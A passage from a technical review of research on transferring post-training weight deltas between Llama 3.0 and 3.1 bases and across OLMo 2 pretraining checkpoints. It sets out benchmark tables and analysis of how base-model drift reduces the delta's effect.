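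None of these percentages are directly comparable to the 37.5% from *merge-accuracy*, which reports no score for Meta's own assistant. That assistant scored about the same when Jindal and colleagues tested it, very likely without the turn markers, and it can score much higher with them. Without a test of both models under the same conditions, it is unclear how much the drift lowered the score.

The Swallow team had already used a delta in its publicly released Llama 3 assistants from July 2024, which combined supervised fine-tuning with a chat vector, according to Swallow-LLM's *Llama3 Swallow* (2024). For the later Llama 3.1 models, *Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B Instruct v0.3* mentions only fine-tuning on synthetic Japanese data.

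### Layers that change their job

A neuron can keep its position but change what it does. This is a more likely explanation of decay in models whose neurons are still in their original order. The changes seem to concentrate in particular layers.

Tran, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Continued Pre-Training*, studied models of several sizes that had learned a second language through continued pretraining. They found that the layers that solve tasks, which they call a "semantic hub", changed little, while the input and output layers adapted to the new language's tokens. Exchanging half of the parameters between the base and the further-trained model lowered performance by only 0.3%.

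If the task-solving layers are still interchangeable, the part of an old delta that applies to them should still fit, and most of the damage should come from the layers at the two ends of the model. The ElChat experiments come close to testing this because they left the middle layers unchanged, so those layers couldn't have been reordered. Llama with the delta still passed only about half as many IFEval prompts as Meta's assistant.

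The kinds of failure also fit this account. Early layers have to recognise the turn markers and late layers determine the output words, so damage to these layers could leave a model able to solve a problem but likely to answer in the wrong language or format. After training on news, Llama 3 could still do arithmetic but often left out the answer marker. Chinese-LLaMA with the Llama 2 delta answered well, but in English.

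In one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, the assistant also differs most from its base in the first and last layers. Wang moved the assistant's layers gradually towards the base's weights, one layer at a time. The loss hardly changed for the middle layers but rose by 0.15 nats for the first layer and 2.76 for the last. An old delta for this model would have to make its most delicate changes in the layers that training on a new language also changes most. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 showed no such peaks, so this may be less of a problem in larger models.

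The evidence on which parts of a layer change is less consistent. Tran and colleagues found larger changes in attention than in the feed-forward parts, and replacing the adapted attention weights badly damaged performance. Gu and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in Qwen. Both results could be right, because Gu and colleagues compared activations after fine-tuning for mathematics, while Tran and colleagues measured weight changes after training on a new language.

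Mixture-of-experts models also seem to specialise in their later layers. In *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026) trained an English-centred model further on many languages. Different languages came to share experts in the early and middle layers, while separate experts for particular languages appeared mainly in the final layers. The final layers would therefore be a sensible place to look first in the Cantonese 30B model, whose developers suspect the router. But a change in how languages share experts in the early and middle layers could also misdirect an old delta.

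Behaviour can also drift in ways that ordinary measures of language modelling don't detect. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pre-training for Language Adaptation* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe) found that leaving English out of the training mix had no effect on how well a model predicted held-out text, but caused it to lose in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, early in training. A delta depends on the base having abilities like this one, and adding it to a base that has lost them won't necessarily restore them.

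Some of the drift may be unnecessary. *Diffract*, which examines continued pretraining on mathematics, code, instructions and ordinary text, found that up to 60% of the updates to attention heads could be removed without a measurable loss of quality. Returning the less important heads to their original weights raised benchmark accuracy by up to 4%. A developer could reset these heads before adding an old delta, so that more of the network matched the base the delta came from. The experiment would take little compute, but nobody appears to have tried it with a post-training delta.

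## From Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1

Meta released Llama 3, which researchers usually call Llama 3.0, in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July, each as a base model and an assistant. Researchers can therefore add the Llama 3.0 delta to the Llama 3.1 base and compare the result with Meta's own Llama 3.1 assistant. Most of the language and news experiments had no comparison this good. Meta also improved its post-training between the two releases, which complicates the comparison.

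### How the two bases are related

Meta hasn't clearly confirmed that it made the 3.1 base by training the 3.0 base further, though researchers who reuse deltas often assume it did. In their notation, Jindal and colleagues define the 3.1 base as the 3.0 base after training on a second dataset. The training overview in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes pretraining on short contexts and then a stage that extends the context to 128,000 tokens, but doesn't mention starting from the 3.0 weights. The model card, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, lists about 15 trillion pretraining tokens and 1.46 million GPU-hours for the 8B model. That is enough computing time to train the model from scratch, but the total could include time spent on 3.0.

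The weights are better evidence. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, counted how many of the bits storing each weight differ between two models. The average was about 4 for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but above 6 for models from different families. If Meta had trained Llama 3.1 from a new random start, the average would almost certainly have been similar to that for different families, so the two bases very probably share an ancestor. That ancestor could be the finished 3.0 base or an earlier checkpoint from which Meta trained both.

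The bit count also gives a rough idea of how far the weights moved. If weights and changes both follow bell curves, as Wang and colleagues assume, a count of 4 corresponds to a change of roughly 10 to 20% of a typical weight's size, well below the drift Shiromani measured in Olmo-3.

Cao and colleagues found that the two official deltas point in notably similar directions, which they attribute to shared post-training data. Deltas from unrelated post-training, such as DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama, were nearly perpendicular to Meta's. The official deltas could hardly be similar if the two bases had their neurons in different orders, so the similarity also suggests that the bases share a common ancestor.

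The two base models also behave similarly. Meta reports an MMLU score of 66.7 for both 8-billion-parameter versions, and their scores differ by at most 3.1 points on the 11 tests reported for both. Llama 3.1 mainly added long contexts and official support for more languages, and few of the experiments below test these additions.

### The old delta on the new base

Lin and colleagues added the 3.0 delta to the 3.1 base at 8 billion parameters. Besides GSM8K, MMLU and IFEval, they used MATH (competition problems), ARC Challenge (school science) and GPQA (graduate-level science). On MATH, the retained share is

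(29.9 − 19.3) / (50.3 − 19.3) = 10.6 / 31.0 = 34%

| Test | 3.1 base | With 3.0 delta | Meta's 3.1 assistant | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 78% |
| MATH | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 | 34% |
| ARC Challenge | 79.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 80% |
| GPQA | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 114% |
| MMLU | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 | −28% |
| IFEval | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 106% |

By these figures, the delta lost two-thirds of its effect on competition mathematics. But Meta's 3.0 assistant, the source of the delta, scored only 28.8 on MATH, so the new model slightly outperformed it. The new model scored 20.4 points below the 3.1 assistant because of skills that Meta's earlier post-training never taught.

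Meta had more resources for post-training in July than it had for Llama 3.0. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, it used the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to improve the smaller models during post-training, and the model card mentions over 25 million synthetic examples. On GSM8K, the new model trails Meta's 3.1 assistant by 6.7 points. The donor scored 81.1, which is 5.4 points below Meta's 3.1 assistant, and this likewise accounts for most of the gap. The other 1.3 points are within the range of chance.

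The negative share on MMLU isn't decay either, because the delta lowered the score by almost the same amount on both bases. The 3.0 assistant scored 64.9, while its own base scored 66.7. Even that drop may come from a difference in prompting. Meta reports nearly identical figures, but it tested its base models with five worked examples in the prompt and its assistants with no examples and written-out reasoning. If Lin and colleagues also prompted the two kinds of model differently, the share combines scores from two different tests.

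### The new delta on the old base

Lin and colleagues also added the 3.1 delta to the 3.0 base, which they call backporting. Together with Meta's two assistants, this gives every combination of base and delta, so the effect of a mismatch can be separated from differences in the quality of the bases and recipes. Let S(b, d) be the score of base b with delta d. The average cost of a mismatch is then

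½ [S(3.0, 3.0) + S(3.1, 3.1) − S(3.0, 3.1) − S(3.1, 3.0)]

Each base and each delta appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the advantage of a better base or a better recipe cancels out if the two effects are additive.

| Test | 3.0 base, 3.0 delta | 3.0 base, 3.1 delta | 3.1 base, 3.0 delta | 3.1 base, 3.1 delta | Cost of mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.1 | 82.8 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 2.5 |
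| MATH | 28.8 | 44.7 | 29.9 | 50.3 | 2.3 |
| ARC Challenge | 82.4 | 83.0 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 0.2 |
| GPQA | 31.5 | 25.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 2.2 |
| MMLU | 64.9 | 70.0 | 65.1 | 72.9 | 1.4 |
| IFEval | 76.6 | 76.6 | 83.3 | 80.5 | −1.4 |

By this measure, decay lowered scores by about two points on the mathematics tests and had no detectable effect on instruction-following. The post-training recipe mattered far more. On MATH, replacing the old delta with the new one added 15.9 points on the old base and 20.4 on the new base, while replacing the base added 1.1 points with the old delta and 5.6 with the new one. GPQA is the exception, since the new delta worked noticeably worse on the old base, but the test has only a few hundred questions, so scores vary a lot by chance.

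Deltas from other developers behave similarly. Tülu 3 is a series of assistants made from Llama 3.1 8B with a publicly documented recipe. Lin and colleagues moved its deltas to the 3.0 base after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning, along with the final delta from its successor, Tülu 3.1. On GSM8K and MATH, all four transferred deltas scored between 2.8 and 5.8 points below the corresponding assistant on the 3.1 base. On IFEval, the supervised fine-tuning delta scored 2.9 points lower, and the other three were within 1.5 points of their counterparts. Deltas from reinforcement learning transferred no worse than those from the earlier stages. Some of the loss in mathematics is probably due to the older base's slightly lower scores.

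The team also tested smaller updates by fine-tuning the 3.0 assistant on about 15,000 examples each in Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, then adding each update to the 3.1 assistant. On a translated version of MMLU, the Turkish update raised the 3.1 assistant's score from 27.7 to 43.2, the same score the fine-tuned 3.0 assistant had reached. The Malagasy update raised the score from 27.6 to 32.3. The Sinhala update lowered it from 33.0 to 32.3, even though it had added 5.7 points to the 3.0 assistant. Random guessing would score 25, so the low starting score in Turkish suggests that the update partly taught the model how to answer the test. Lin and colleagues didn't fine-tune the 3.1 assistant directly, so it is unknown how much of the gain from doing so the transferred updates retain.

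### Twelve tests at 70 billion parameters

Cao and colleagues tested the 3.0 delta on both sizes of the 3.1 base. The table gives the 70B results for eight of their 12 tests, including HumanEval (programming), API-Bank (calling software tools) and MGSM (arithmetic in several languages).

| Test | Donor (3.0 assistant) | 3.1 base with 3.0 delta | Meta's 3.1 assistant | New model as share of 3.1 assistant |
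|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 82.0 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 98% |
| IFEval | 81.5 | 83.9 | 87.7 | 96% |
| HumanEval | 80.5 | 78.7 | 80.5 | 98% |
| GSM8K | 93.3 | 92.3 | 95.4 | 97% |
| MATH | 50.0 | 49.8 | 66.2 | 75% |
| GPQA | 40.6 | 42.2 | 46.7 | 90% |
| API-Bank | 85.2 | 82.9 | 90.0 | 92% |
| MGSM | 84.1 | 84.1 | 87.0 | 97% |
| Average of all 12 | 76.2 | 75.9 | 80.1 | 95% |

The donor also averages 95% of the 3.1 assistant's score, so the shortcut lost almost nothing at 70B but didn't improve scores on these tests. A developer who already had the 3.0 assistant would have needed another reason to change the base, such as the longer context.

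At 8B, the new model averaged 90% of the 3.1 assistant's score, compared with 89% for the donor. Much of the remaining gap was in tool use. On API-Bank, the donor scored 48.9, the new model 51.9 and the 3.1 assistant 82.1. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists tool use as a feature of the 3.1 assistants but not of the 3.0 ones.

Across more than 500 measurements at each size, the formula that Cao and colleagues use for prediction (the new base's score plus the donor's gain) explained over 99% of the variation, and actual scores were about 98% of the predicted ones. Such a close fit is easier to get when scores run from near 0 to near 100, and it hides some large errors. For API-Bank at 70B, the formula gives

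13.3 + (85.2 − 37.9) = 60.6

and the actual score was 82.9. The 3.1 base had scored much lower than the 3.0 base, probably because it less often replied in a form that the test could read, and the delta fixed that. Here the donor's score of 85.2 was a far better guide than the formula.

The team also varied the scale factor from 0.5 to 1.5. Performance changed little over much of that range and mostly peaked near 1, so, unlike with Chinese-LLaMA, the old delta didn't need to be scaled down.

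### A medical delta and an invented biography

Cao and colleagues took a second delta from Bio-Medical-Llama, a medical assistant that they describe as fine-tuned from the Llama 3.0 8B base. On six medical subjects in MMLU, Bio-Medical-Llama averaged 93.0, the 3.1 base with the medical delta averaged 89.8, and Meta's general 3.0 assistant averaged about 77. The medical delta thus kept roughly four-fifths of its lead over the general assistant. Adding half of the medical delta and half of Meta's 3.1 delta lowered the medical average to 84.1 but raised IFEval from 75.4 to 82.3. A developer can trade some specialist knowledge for better general behaviour this way, although Cao and colleagues tested only this half-and-half mix.

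They also tested base models that they had pretrained further on what they call a new domain, which was a single invented biography of a "Dr. Fantasy", a little over a thousand words long. They trained the 8B model for 125 steps and the 70B model for 60, or about half a million tokens at most, so the models saw the same text many times. They then added a delta, apparently that of Llama 3.1 itself. Both models answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the biography correctly, while Meta's assistants, which had never seen it, got none right.

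| 8B model | Meta's 3.1 assistant | Base trained on the biography, with delta |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.4 | 69.3 |
| IFEval | 71.5 | 73.9 |
| GSM8K | 84.4 | 83.0 |
| HumanEval | 69.5 | 60.4 |
| MGSM | 68.8 | 61.6 |
| BFCL (tool calls) | 67.9 | 56.5 |

Knowledge and instruction-following survived, but programming, multilingual arithmetic and tool calls got worse. Tool calls have to match an exact format, so their decline resembles the missing answer markers after Llama 3's news training. The 70B model lost less, and its largest drop was 4.4 points, also on tool calls. Cao and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including imperfect transfer, variation in the test set-up and the lack of a final stage with a falling learning rate. Repeating one short text so many times is much harsher than ordinary continued pretraining, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a delta would perform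 after training on a real medical or legal corpus.

### Why the IFEval results disagree

Three teams tested the 3.0 delta on the 3.1 8B base with IFEval. They disagree about whether the result beats Meta's 3.1 assistant.

| Source | 3.0 assistant | 3.1 base with 3.0 delta | 3.1 assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 76.6 | 83.3 | 80.5 |
| Cao and colleagues | 66.2 | 72.3 | 71.5 |
| Jindal and colleagues | 35.3 | 29.4 | 35.5 |
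| Meta | 76.8 | – | 80.4 |

Differences in scoring explain only a small part of the disagreement. Lin and colleagues averaged strict and loose accuracy, while the table's figures from Jindal and colleagues are for whole prompts under strict scoring. Jindal and colleagues also report the other three standard IFEval scores. Averaging all four raises the 3.1 assistant to 45.4 and the model with the old delta to 39.0. Both scores are still far below Lin's figures, and the model with the old delta still trails by 6.5 points on average and by at least 6 on each of the four scores.

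The prompts probably account for most of the difference between the two papers' absolute scores. Lin and colleagues followed Meta's evaluation setup and came within 0.2 points of Meta's published score for each assistant. Jindal and colleagues very likely tested without the turn markers. Omitting them can lower the 3.1 assistant's score by nearly 30 points under strict scoring.

Whether the prompt includes the markers could also change the ranking. Post-training teaches a model to answer inside the markers, and its behaviour in plain text is a side effect that may depend more on the base. A delta could then transfer well in normal use but badly in a plain-text test. Nobody has tested the four combinations of base and delta both with and without markers. Doing so would show whether this is right and would take only a few hours of computing.

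Chance alone may explain the rest. On IFEval's 541 prompts, Lin's 2.8-point lead for the old delta is too small to be reliable. Cao's scores all match whole numbers of prompts out of 130, after rounding, so the team probably used a sample of that size. If so, the lead at 8B is one prompt and the 3.8-point deficit at 70B is five. Jindal's 6.1-point deficit, or 33 prompts, is harder to attribute to chance.

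But in the opposite direction, Jindal and colleagues found that the 3.1 delta on the 3.0 base scored 37.5, higher than either official assistant. Averaged over both directions, a mismatch lowered the score by 1.9 points in their study and raised it by 1.4 in Lin's, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The two studies differ on which mismatched pair is better, but neither shows that a mismatch does much harm to instruction-following.

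### Choosing between an old delta and a new recipe

If a base model has changed no more than Llama 3.1 did, a developer has little reason to repeat the old post-training recipe, which would probably gain only a couple of points in mathematics over reusing the old delta. A better recipe can add more, because no adjustment to the old delta will supply skills that the donor model never had. The gains of 20 points on MATH and 30 on API-Bank at 8B show how much new post-training can add, although few teams could match Meta's data or its 405-billion-parameter model.

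If someone else has published a delta from a better recipe, borrowing it may be the best choice, even if it comes from a newer base. Jindal and colleagues tried this on DocChat, the Cerebras model based on Llama 3.0. Its strict IFEval score rose from 20.9 to 32.9 with the 3.0 delta and to 39.7 with the 3.1 delta. On GSM8K with strict scoring, however, the 3.1 delta did worse than the 3.0 delta (69.9 compared to 77.5), so a developer should try both. Adding each one takes minutes. The tests should use the same prompt format as the finished product and include harmful requests, because none of the three teams checked whether models still refused them after the transfer.

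## OLMo 2 checkpoints, where an old delta can do harm

Exchanging deltas between Llama 3.0 and 3.1 lowered mathematics scores by a couple of points. In a second experiment by Lin and colleagues, on the open model OLMo 2 7B, an old delta lowered a score by as much as 48 points. They took five checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from a single pretraining run, fine-tuned each on the same mathematics examples and added each delta to the other four bases. Because the fine-tuning was always the same, a better recipe can't explain the results, though it could for Llama. The drawback of this setup is that the deltas reflect only mathematics training, not the full range of assistant behaviour.

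### Five checkpoints from one run

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of pretraining. The first covers 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% of them from the web. The second, called mid-training, covers 50 billion tokens. About half of these are carefully filtered web pages, a fifth are mathematics, and the rest includes instruction data, academic papers and Wikipedia. Each training step processes 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, so the checkpoints' step counts convert to tokens as follows.

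| Checkpoint | Stage | Steps into the stage | Tokens into the stage | Tokens since the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General pretraining | 300,000 | 1.26 trillion | – |
| 2 | General pretraining | 600,000 | 2.52 trillion | 1.26 trillion |
| 3 | End of general pretraining | 929,000 | 3.90 trillion | 1.38 trillion |
| 4 | Middle of mid-training | 6,000 | 25 billion | 25 billion |
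| 5 | End of mid-training | 12,000 | 50 billion | 25 billion |

Checkpoint 5 differs slightly from the released base model. The developers ran mid-training three times with the data in different orders and released the average of the three resulting models. Checkpoint 5 seems to be the end of a single run, since it scores 65.5 on GSM8K and the released base scores 67.2.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on 220,000 synthetic mathematics problems with solutions from the Tülu 3 collection, because training on a full set of instruction data five times would have taken too much compute. The table gives the GSM8K score for every pairing of checkpoint and delta. When a checkpoint is paired with its own delta, the score is that of direct fine-tuning.

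| Base | No delta | Delta 1 | Delta 2 | Delta 3 | Delta 4 | Delta 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 13.2 | 45.1 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 19.4 | 26.6 | 50.7 | 25.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 39.8 | 60.4 | 22.6 | 24.0 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 64.5 | 27.5 | 25.9 | 68.6 | 75.7 | 72.9 |
| Checkpoint 5 | 65.5 | 19.6 | 17.3 | 70.3 | 77.1 | 75.5 |

The bottom row is the case a developer would face, with a finished base and a choice of older deltas. Delta 4 raised checkpoint 5 from 65.5 to 77.1, compared with 75.5 for direct fine-tuning. That lead is 21 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, which could be chance, but the delta clearly lost very little. Delta 3 reached only 70.3, a retained share of 48%. Delta 1 dragged the score down to 19.6, so the model would have been far better off without it. (The paper's text once gives this figure as 10.6, but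 its tables agree on 19.6.)

### Token counts miss the break

Delta 2 raised checkpoint 3's score by 15.4 points and lowered checkpoint 4's by 38.6. Checkpoint 4 is less than 2% further from checkpoint 2 in training tokens than checkpoint 3 is, but the training stage changed between checkpoints 3 and 4.

Retained shares between neighbouring checkpoints show the same thing on a smaller scale.

| Delta moved | Tokens between the bases | Retained share |
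|---|---|---|
| From checkpoint 1 to 2 | 1.26 trillion | 23% |
| From checkpoint 2 to 3 | 1.38 trillion | 43% |
| From checkpoint 3 to 4 | 25 billion | 37% |
| From checkpoint 4 to 5 | 25 billion | 116% |

The first 25 billion tokens of mid-training did about as much damage as 1.4 trillion tokens of general pretraining, and the next 25 billion did no damage that this test could detect. The last two shares are rough because direct fine-tuning gained only 10 or 11 points on those bases, so one point of noise moves each share by about 10 percentage points.

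The two halves of mid-training differ in learning rate as well as in distance from the stage change. The learning rate falls linearly to zero over the stage, so its average is three times as high in the first half as in the second. The weights therefore probably changed more between checkpoints 3 and 4 than between checkpoints 4 and 5, even though both intervals cover the same number of tokens.

### Did anyone measure connectivity?

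Lin and colleagues sort the checkpoints into two groups, one from general pretraining and one from mid-training, and conclude that deltas transfer best between bases that are linearly connected. The abstract of the published paper says the experiments "reveal" this, but the only evidence is the matrix of transfer results. Lin and colleagues report no measurement of the loss barrier between any two checkpoints, so they infer the connection from successful transfer and then use it to explain the transfer.

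Measuring a barrier would need no training. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) measures barriers between consecutive checkpoints of other pretraining runs. The two checkpoints would need to have about the same loss on the test text, because the definition in *BUMP* (2026) assumes this. Checkpoints 3 and 4 differ by 40 points on GSM8K, so ordinary web text would be a better choice than arithmetic.

There is reason to doubt that such a test would find a barrier at the stage change. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reports that linear connectivity is common between models that share an early part of their training, and checkpoint 4 was trained directly from checkpoint 3. The mid-training runs also seem well connected to one another. Walsh and colleagues averaged the weights of three runs on each of six data mixes, and the averages matched or beat the best single run on every measure with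 one exception. On one mix, averaging lowered the score on 200 GSM8K questions from 60.5 to 43.0, so arithmetic may be more easily disturbed than other skills.

The two groups are also unlikely to be clusters in weight space. At each step, OLMo 2's optimiser moves each weight by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the sum of the learning rates over all the steps between two checkpoints gives a crude limit on how far the weights could have moved. Under the published schedule, and assuming that mid-training began at the learning rate where general pretraining stopped, this sum is more than 200 times as large between checkpoints 1 and 2 as between checkpoints 3 and 4. The true distances differ by less because steps partly cancel out, but checkpoint 3 is still very probably much closer to checkpoint 4 than to checkpoint 2.

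Connectivity is also the same in both directions, so it can't by itself explain why delta 3 raised checkpoint 4 by 4.1 points while delta 4 left checkpoint 3 slightly below where it started. What the deltas contain must matter too.

In another experiment in the same paper, Lin and colleagues added the full post-training delta of the official OLMo 2 7B assistant, including the changes from reinforcement learning, to earlier checkpoints. The results are hard to reconcile with two separate groups.

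| Base | GSM8K alone | GSM8K with delta | IFEval alone | IFEval with delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint earlier than the other five | 2.5 | 2.0 | 12.2 | 13.3 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 24.4 | 40.2 | 15.7 | 68.3 |
| Mid-training, 7,000 steps | 63.7 | 82.8 | 16.1 | 72.1 |
| Released base | 67.2 | 85.3 | 23.0 | 75.6 |

The delta adds 52.6 points to the IFEval scores of both the released base and checkpoint 3, which are on opposite sides of the stage change. On GSM8K, it adds 18.1 points to the released base and 15.8 to checkpoint 3. Such similar gains would be surprising, though not impossible, if there were a barrier between the two bases. Nobody ran the full post-training recipe on checkpoint 3, so the retained share is unknown.

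A base model can, however, be too early in its training for any delta to help. Adding the delta to the earliest checkpoint lowered its MMLU score from 25.0, which is what guessing gives, to 1.4. A score so far below chance means that the model had mostly stopped producing answers that could be scored.

### A skill the base could lose

The break looks so sharp partly because the later bases scored much higher without the delta. With delta 1, checkpoints 2 to 5 score 26.6, 32.0, 27.5 and 19.6. These scores are all in the same low range, which is an improvement for a base that scored 19 but a large drop for one that scored 65.

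Results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, support this reading.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 2, fine-tuned directly | 50.7 | 17.6 |
| Checkpoint 3, fine-tuned directly | 60.4 | 21.6 |
| Checkpoint 4 alone | 64.5 | 11.6 |
| Checkpoint 4 with delta 1 | 27.5 | 19.2 |
| Checkpoint 5 alone | 65.5 | 16.6 |
| Checkpoint 5 with delta 1 | 19.6 | 15.6 |

Adding delta 1 to checkpoint 4 cut its GSM8K score by more than half but raised its MATH500 score by 7.6 points. It is odd for a model to get better at competition problems while getting worse at grade-school arithmetic. The directly fine-tuned models with similar MATH500 scores answer 50 to 60% of GSM8K questions correctly, while this model answers only 27.5%.

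The prompts may explain the discrepancy. Lin and colleagues put eight worked examples before each GSM8K question and none before the MATH500 problems. The old delta might have damaged the model's ability to use the examples, or made its replies harder to score, while leaving it able to do the arithmetic. Llama 3 had a similar problem after training on news, when it gave correct answers without the marker shown in the examples. Reading a few dozen of the failed replies would show whether this is the cause.

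### Mathematics in mid-training

Mid-training gave the model much of the ability that the deltas were meant to add. Direct fine-tuning added 36 points to checkpoint 3 but only 11 to checkpoint 4, because checkpoint 4 could already solve most of the problems.

The overlap may extend to the examples themselves. The mid-training mix includes TuluMath, a dataset of 220,000 documents that Walsh and colleagues made by asking GPT-4o to write and solve problems from the viewpoints of invented people. Lin and colleagues' fine-tuning set is also a Tülu collection of 220,000 problems written this way. Neither group says the two datasets are the same, but they very likely share most of their contents. If so, checkpoint 4 had already been trained on about half of the fine-tuning set before fine-tuning, and checkpoint 5 on all of it.

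This would account for the lopsided transfer between checkpoints 3 and 4. Delta 3 contains broad training in word problems, most of which checkpoint 4 had already learned, while delta 4 contains only refinements, which are of little use to a model that hasn't learned the basics. It would also explain why the official assistant's delta, which came from far broader training, did so much better than delta 5 on checkpoint 3.

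Walsh and colleagues' experiments show how little text such a change requires. Mid-training on the ordinary web mix, with the learning rate falling to zero as usual, lowered the score on their 200 GSM8K questions from 28.5 to 27.0. Training on only 576 million tokens, about a third of them mathematics, raised it to 63.5, so the new skill came from the data rather than the falling learning rate.

That doesn't prove that the data also caused the harm. A model mid-trained on ordinary web text would make a good control. If deltas 1 and 2 damaged its general language ability as much as they damage checkpoint 4's, the mathematics data would not be to blame. GSM8K wouldn't work as the test, because the score of a base model that starts at 27 can't fall far.

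Developers now commonly train in stages like these. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a mid-training stage for the next OLMo generation, with 100 billion tokens that again include mathematics and instruction data, as well as reasoning examples. Anyone who makes a delta before such a stage and adds it afterward will be transferring it across a similar change in training.

### Are stronger bases better at using old deltas?

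Lin and colleagues also propose that a base must reach a certain level of ability before it can make good use of another checkpoint's delta. They point to direct fine-tuning's lead over the best borrowed delta, which is 26.1 points at checkpoint 1, 24.1 at checkpoint 2, 20.6 at checkpoint 3 and 2.8 at checkpoint 4. At checkpoint 5, the borrowed delta leads by 1.6 points.

Part of this trend is arithmetic, since a gap can't be very large when direct fine-tuning adds only 10 points. The bigger problem is that ability and distance change together. Checkpoints 4 and 5 each have a neighbour 25 billion tokens away, while checkpoint 1's nearest neighbour is 1.26 trillion tokens away, so the weak bases never received a delta from a nearby checkpoint.

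Ai2 has released thousands of intermediate checkpoints, so this would be easy to test. A researcher could fine-tune a checkpoint from 6,000 steps before checkpoint 1 and add its delta to checkpoint 1. If that delta worked as well as delta 4 did on checkpoint 5, then having the checkpoints close together would be enough, and strength would hardly matter.

### Longer pretraining makes weights more sensitive

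An old delta might also do more harm to later checkpoints because their weights tolerate less disturbance. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this by pretraining small models (15 to 90 million parameters) on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, then adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise worsened its predictions. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also worsened predictions more in models that had trained longer.

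They explain the pattern with a simple linear network that learns features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Each new feature improves the predictions but adds another direction in which noise can spoil them. If the nth feature has strength σ, the network has width d and the noise has size γ, then learning that feature changes the loss of the noisy network by at least

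(2dγ² − σ)σ

Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 can lower the noisy network's loss by up to 3, but learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by at least 0.06. Once pretraining reaches features this weak, it makes the noisy network worse, although the clean one keeps improving. With more noise, this happens earlier.

For a reused delta, the mismatch R corresponds to the noise. The longer the base trains, the more an old delta would then harm it, even if the mismatch stopped growing, and in practice the mismatch usually grows too. The analogy is loose, because R isn't random and Springer and colleagues measured the loss on general text rather than on arithmetic.

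Some of the OLMo 2 results are consistent with this. Between checkpoints 4 and 5, the base improved by a point, but its scores with deltas 1 and 2 fell by about 8 points each. The extra tokens are an unlikely cause, since 25 billion is less than 1% of what the model had already trained on. The falling learning rate is a more likely one, because a model that settles towards a minimum may tolerate less change to its weights. Springer and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their tests on public checkpoints, which had each stopped at a different learning rate. They avoid it in their small models by training each one until the rate reaches zero.

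Greater sensitivity doesn't seem to have made OLMo 2 7B harder to fine-tune directly. Its GSM8K score after fine-tuning rises from 45.1 to 60.4 over general pretraining. Springer and colleagues likewise saw no harm from longer pretraining at 7 billion parameters, up to 3 trillion tokens. They did find harm in the older OLMo-1B, which scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval when they tuned it after 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. An old delta is fixed and added in one step, so it can't adapt to a sensitive base the way direct fine-tuning can.

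The matrix also uses every delta at full strength. Scaling the deltas down might have turned some of the losses into modest gains, particularly if sensitivity is the main cause, because the excess loss from a small disturbance shrinks with the square of its size.

### Fine-tuning after the addition

Several methods try to correct a delta before adding it. Rinaldi and colleagues report that their gradient-based filter works better than adding the whole delta. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) say in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* that earlier methods of this kind still fall well short of direct fine-tuning, and they propose one that aligns the old and new models more fully. No one has published a test of either method on these OLMo 2 checkpoints.

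In a simpler approach, Lin and colleagues added the delta and then fine-tuned the result on the same 220,000 examples. The table gives GSM8K scores for checkpoint 5.

| Delta added first | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 75.5 |
| Delta 1 | 19.6 | 78.6 |
| Delta 2 | 17.3 | 78.7 |
| Delta 3 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Delta 4 | 77.1 | 77.2 |

Fine-tuning repaired the harm. Even the model that started from delta 1 finished 3.1 points above direct fine-tuning. All 20 combinations of a base and a borrowed delta beat direct fine-tuning on GSM8K, by 0.5 to 6.9 points, and 17 of the 20 did on MATH500. The models that started from a delta also learned faster. Qin and colleagues had found the same benefit with RoBERTa, where old adapters were better starting points than random values.

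Most of the mathematics that checkpoint 5 learned in mid-training must have survived the addition of delta 1, even though the score fell to 19.6, because fine-tuning then raised it to 78.6. The same fine-tuning takes checkpoint 3, which never went through mid-training, to only 60.4, or to 63.7 at best with a borrowed delta. If delta 1 had erased what checkpoint 5 learned in mid-training, its score after fine-tuning should have been close to those.

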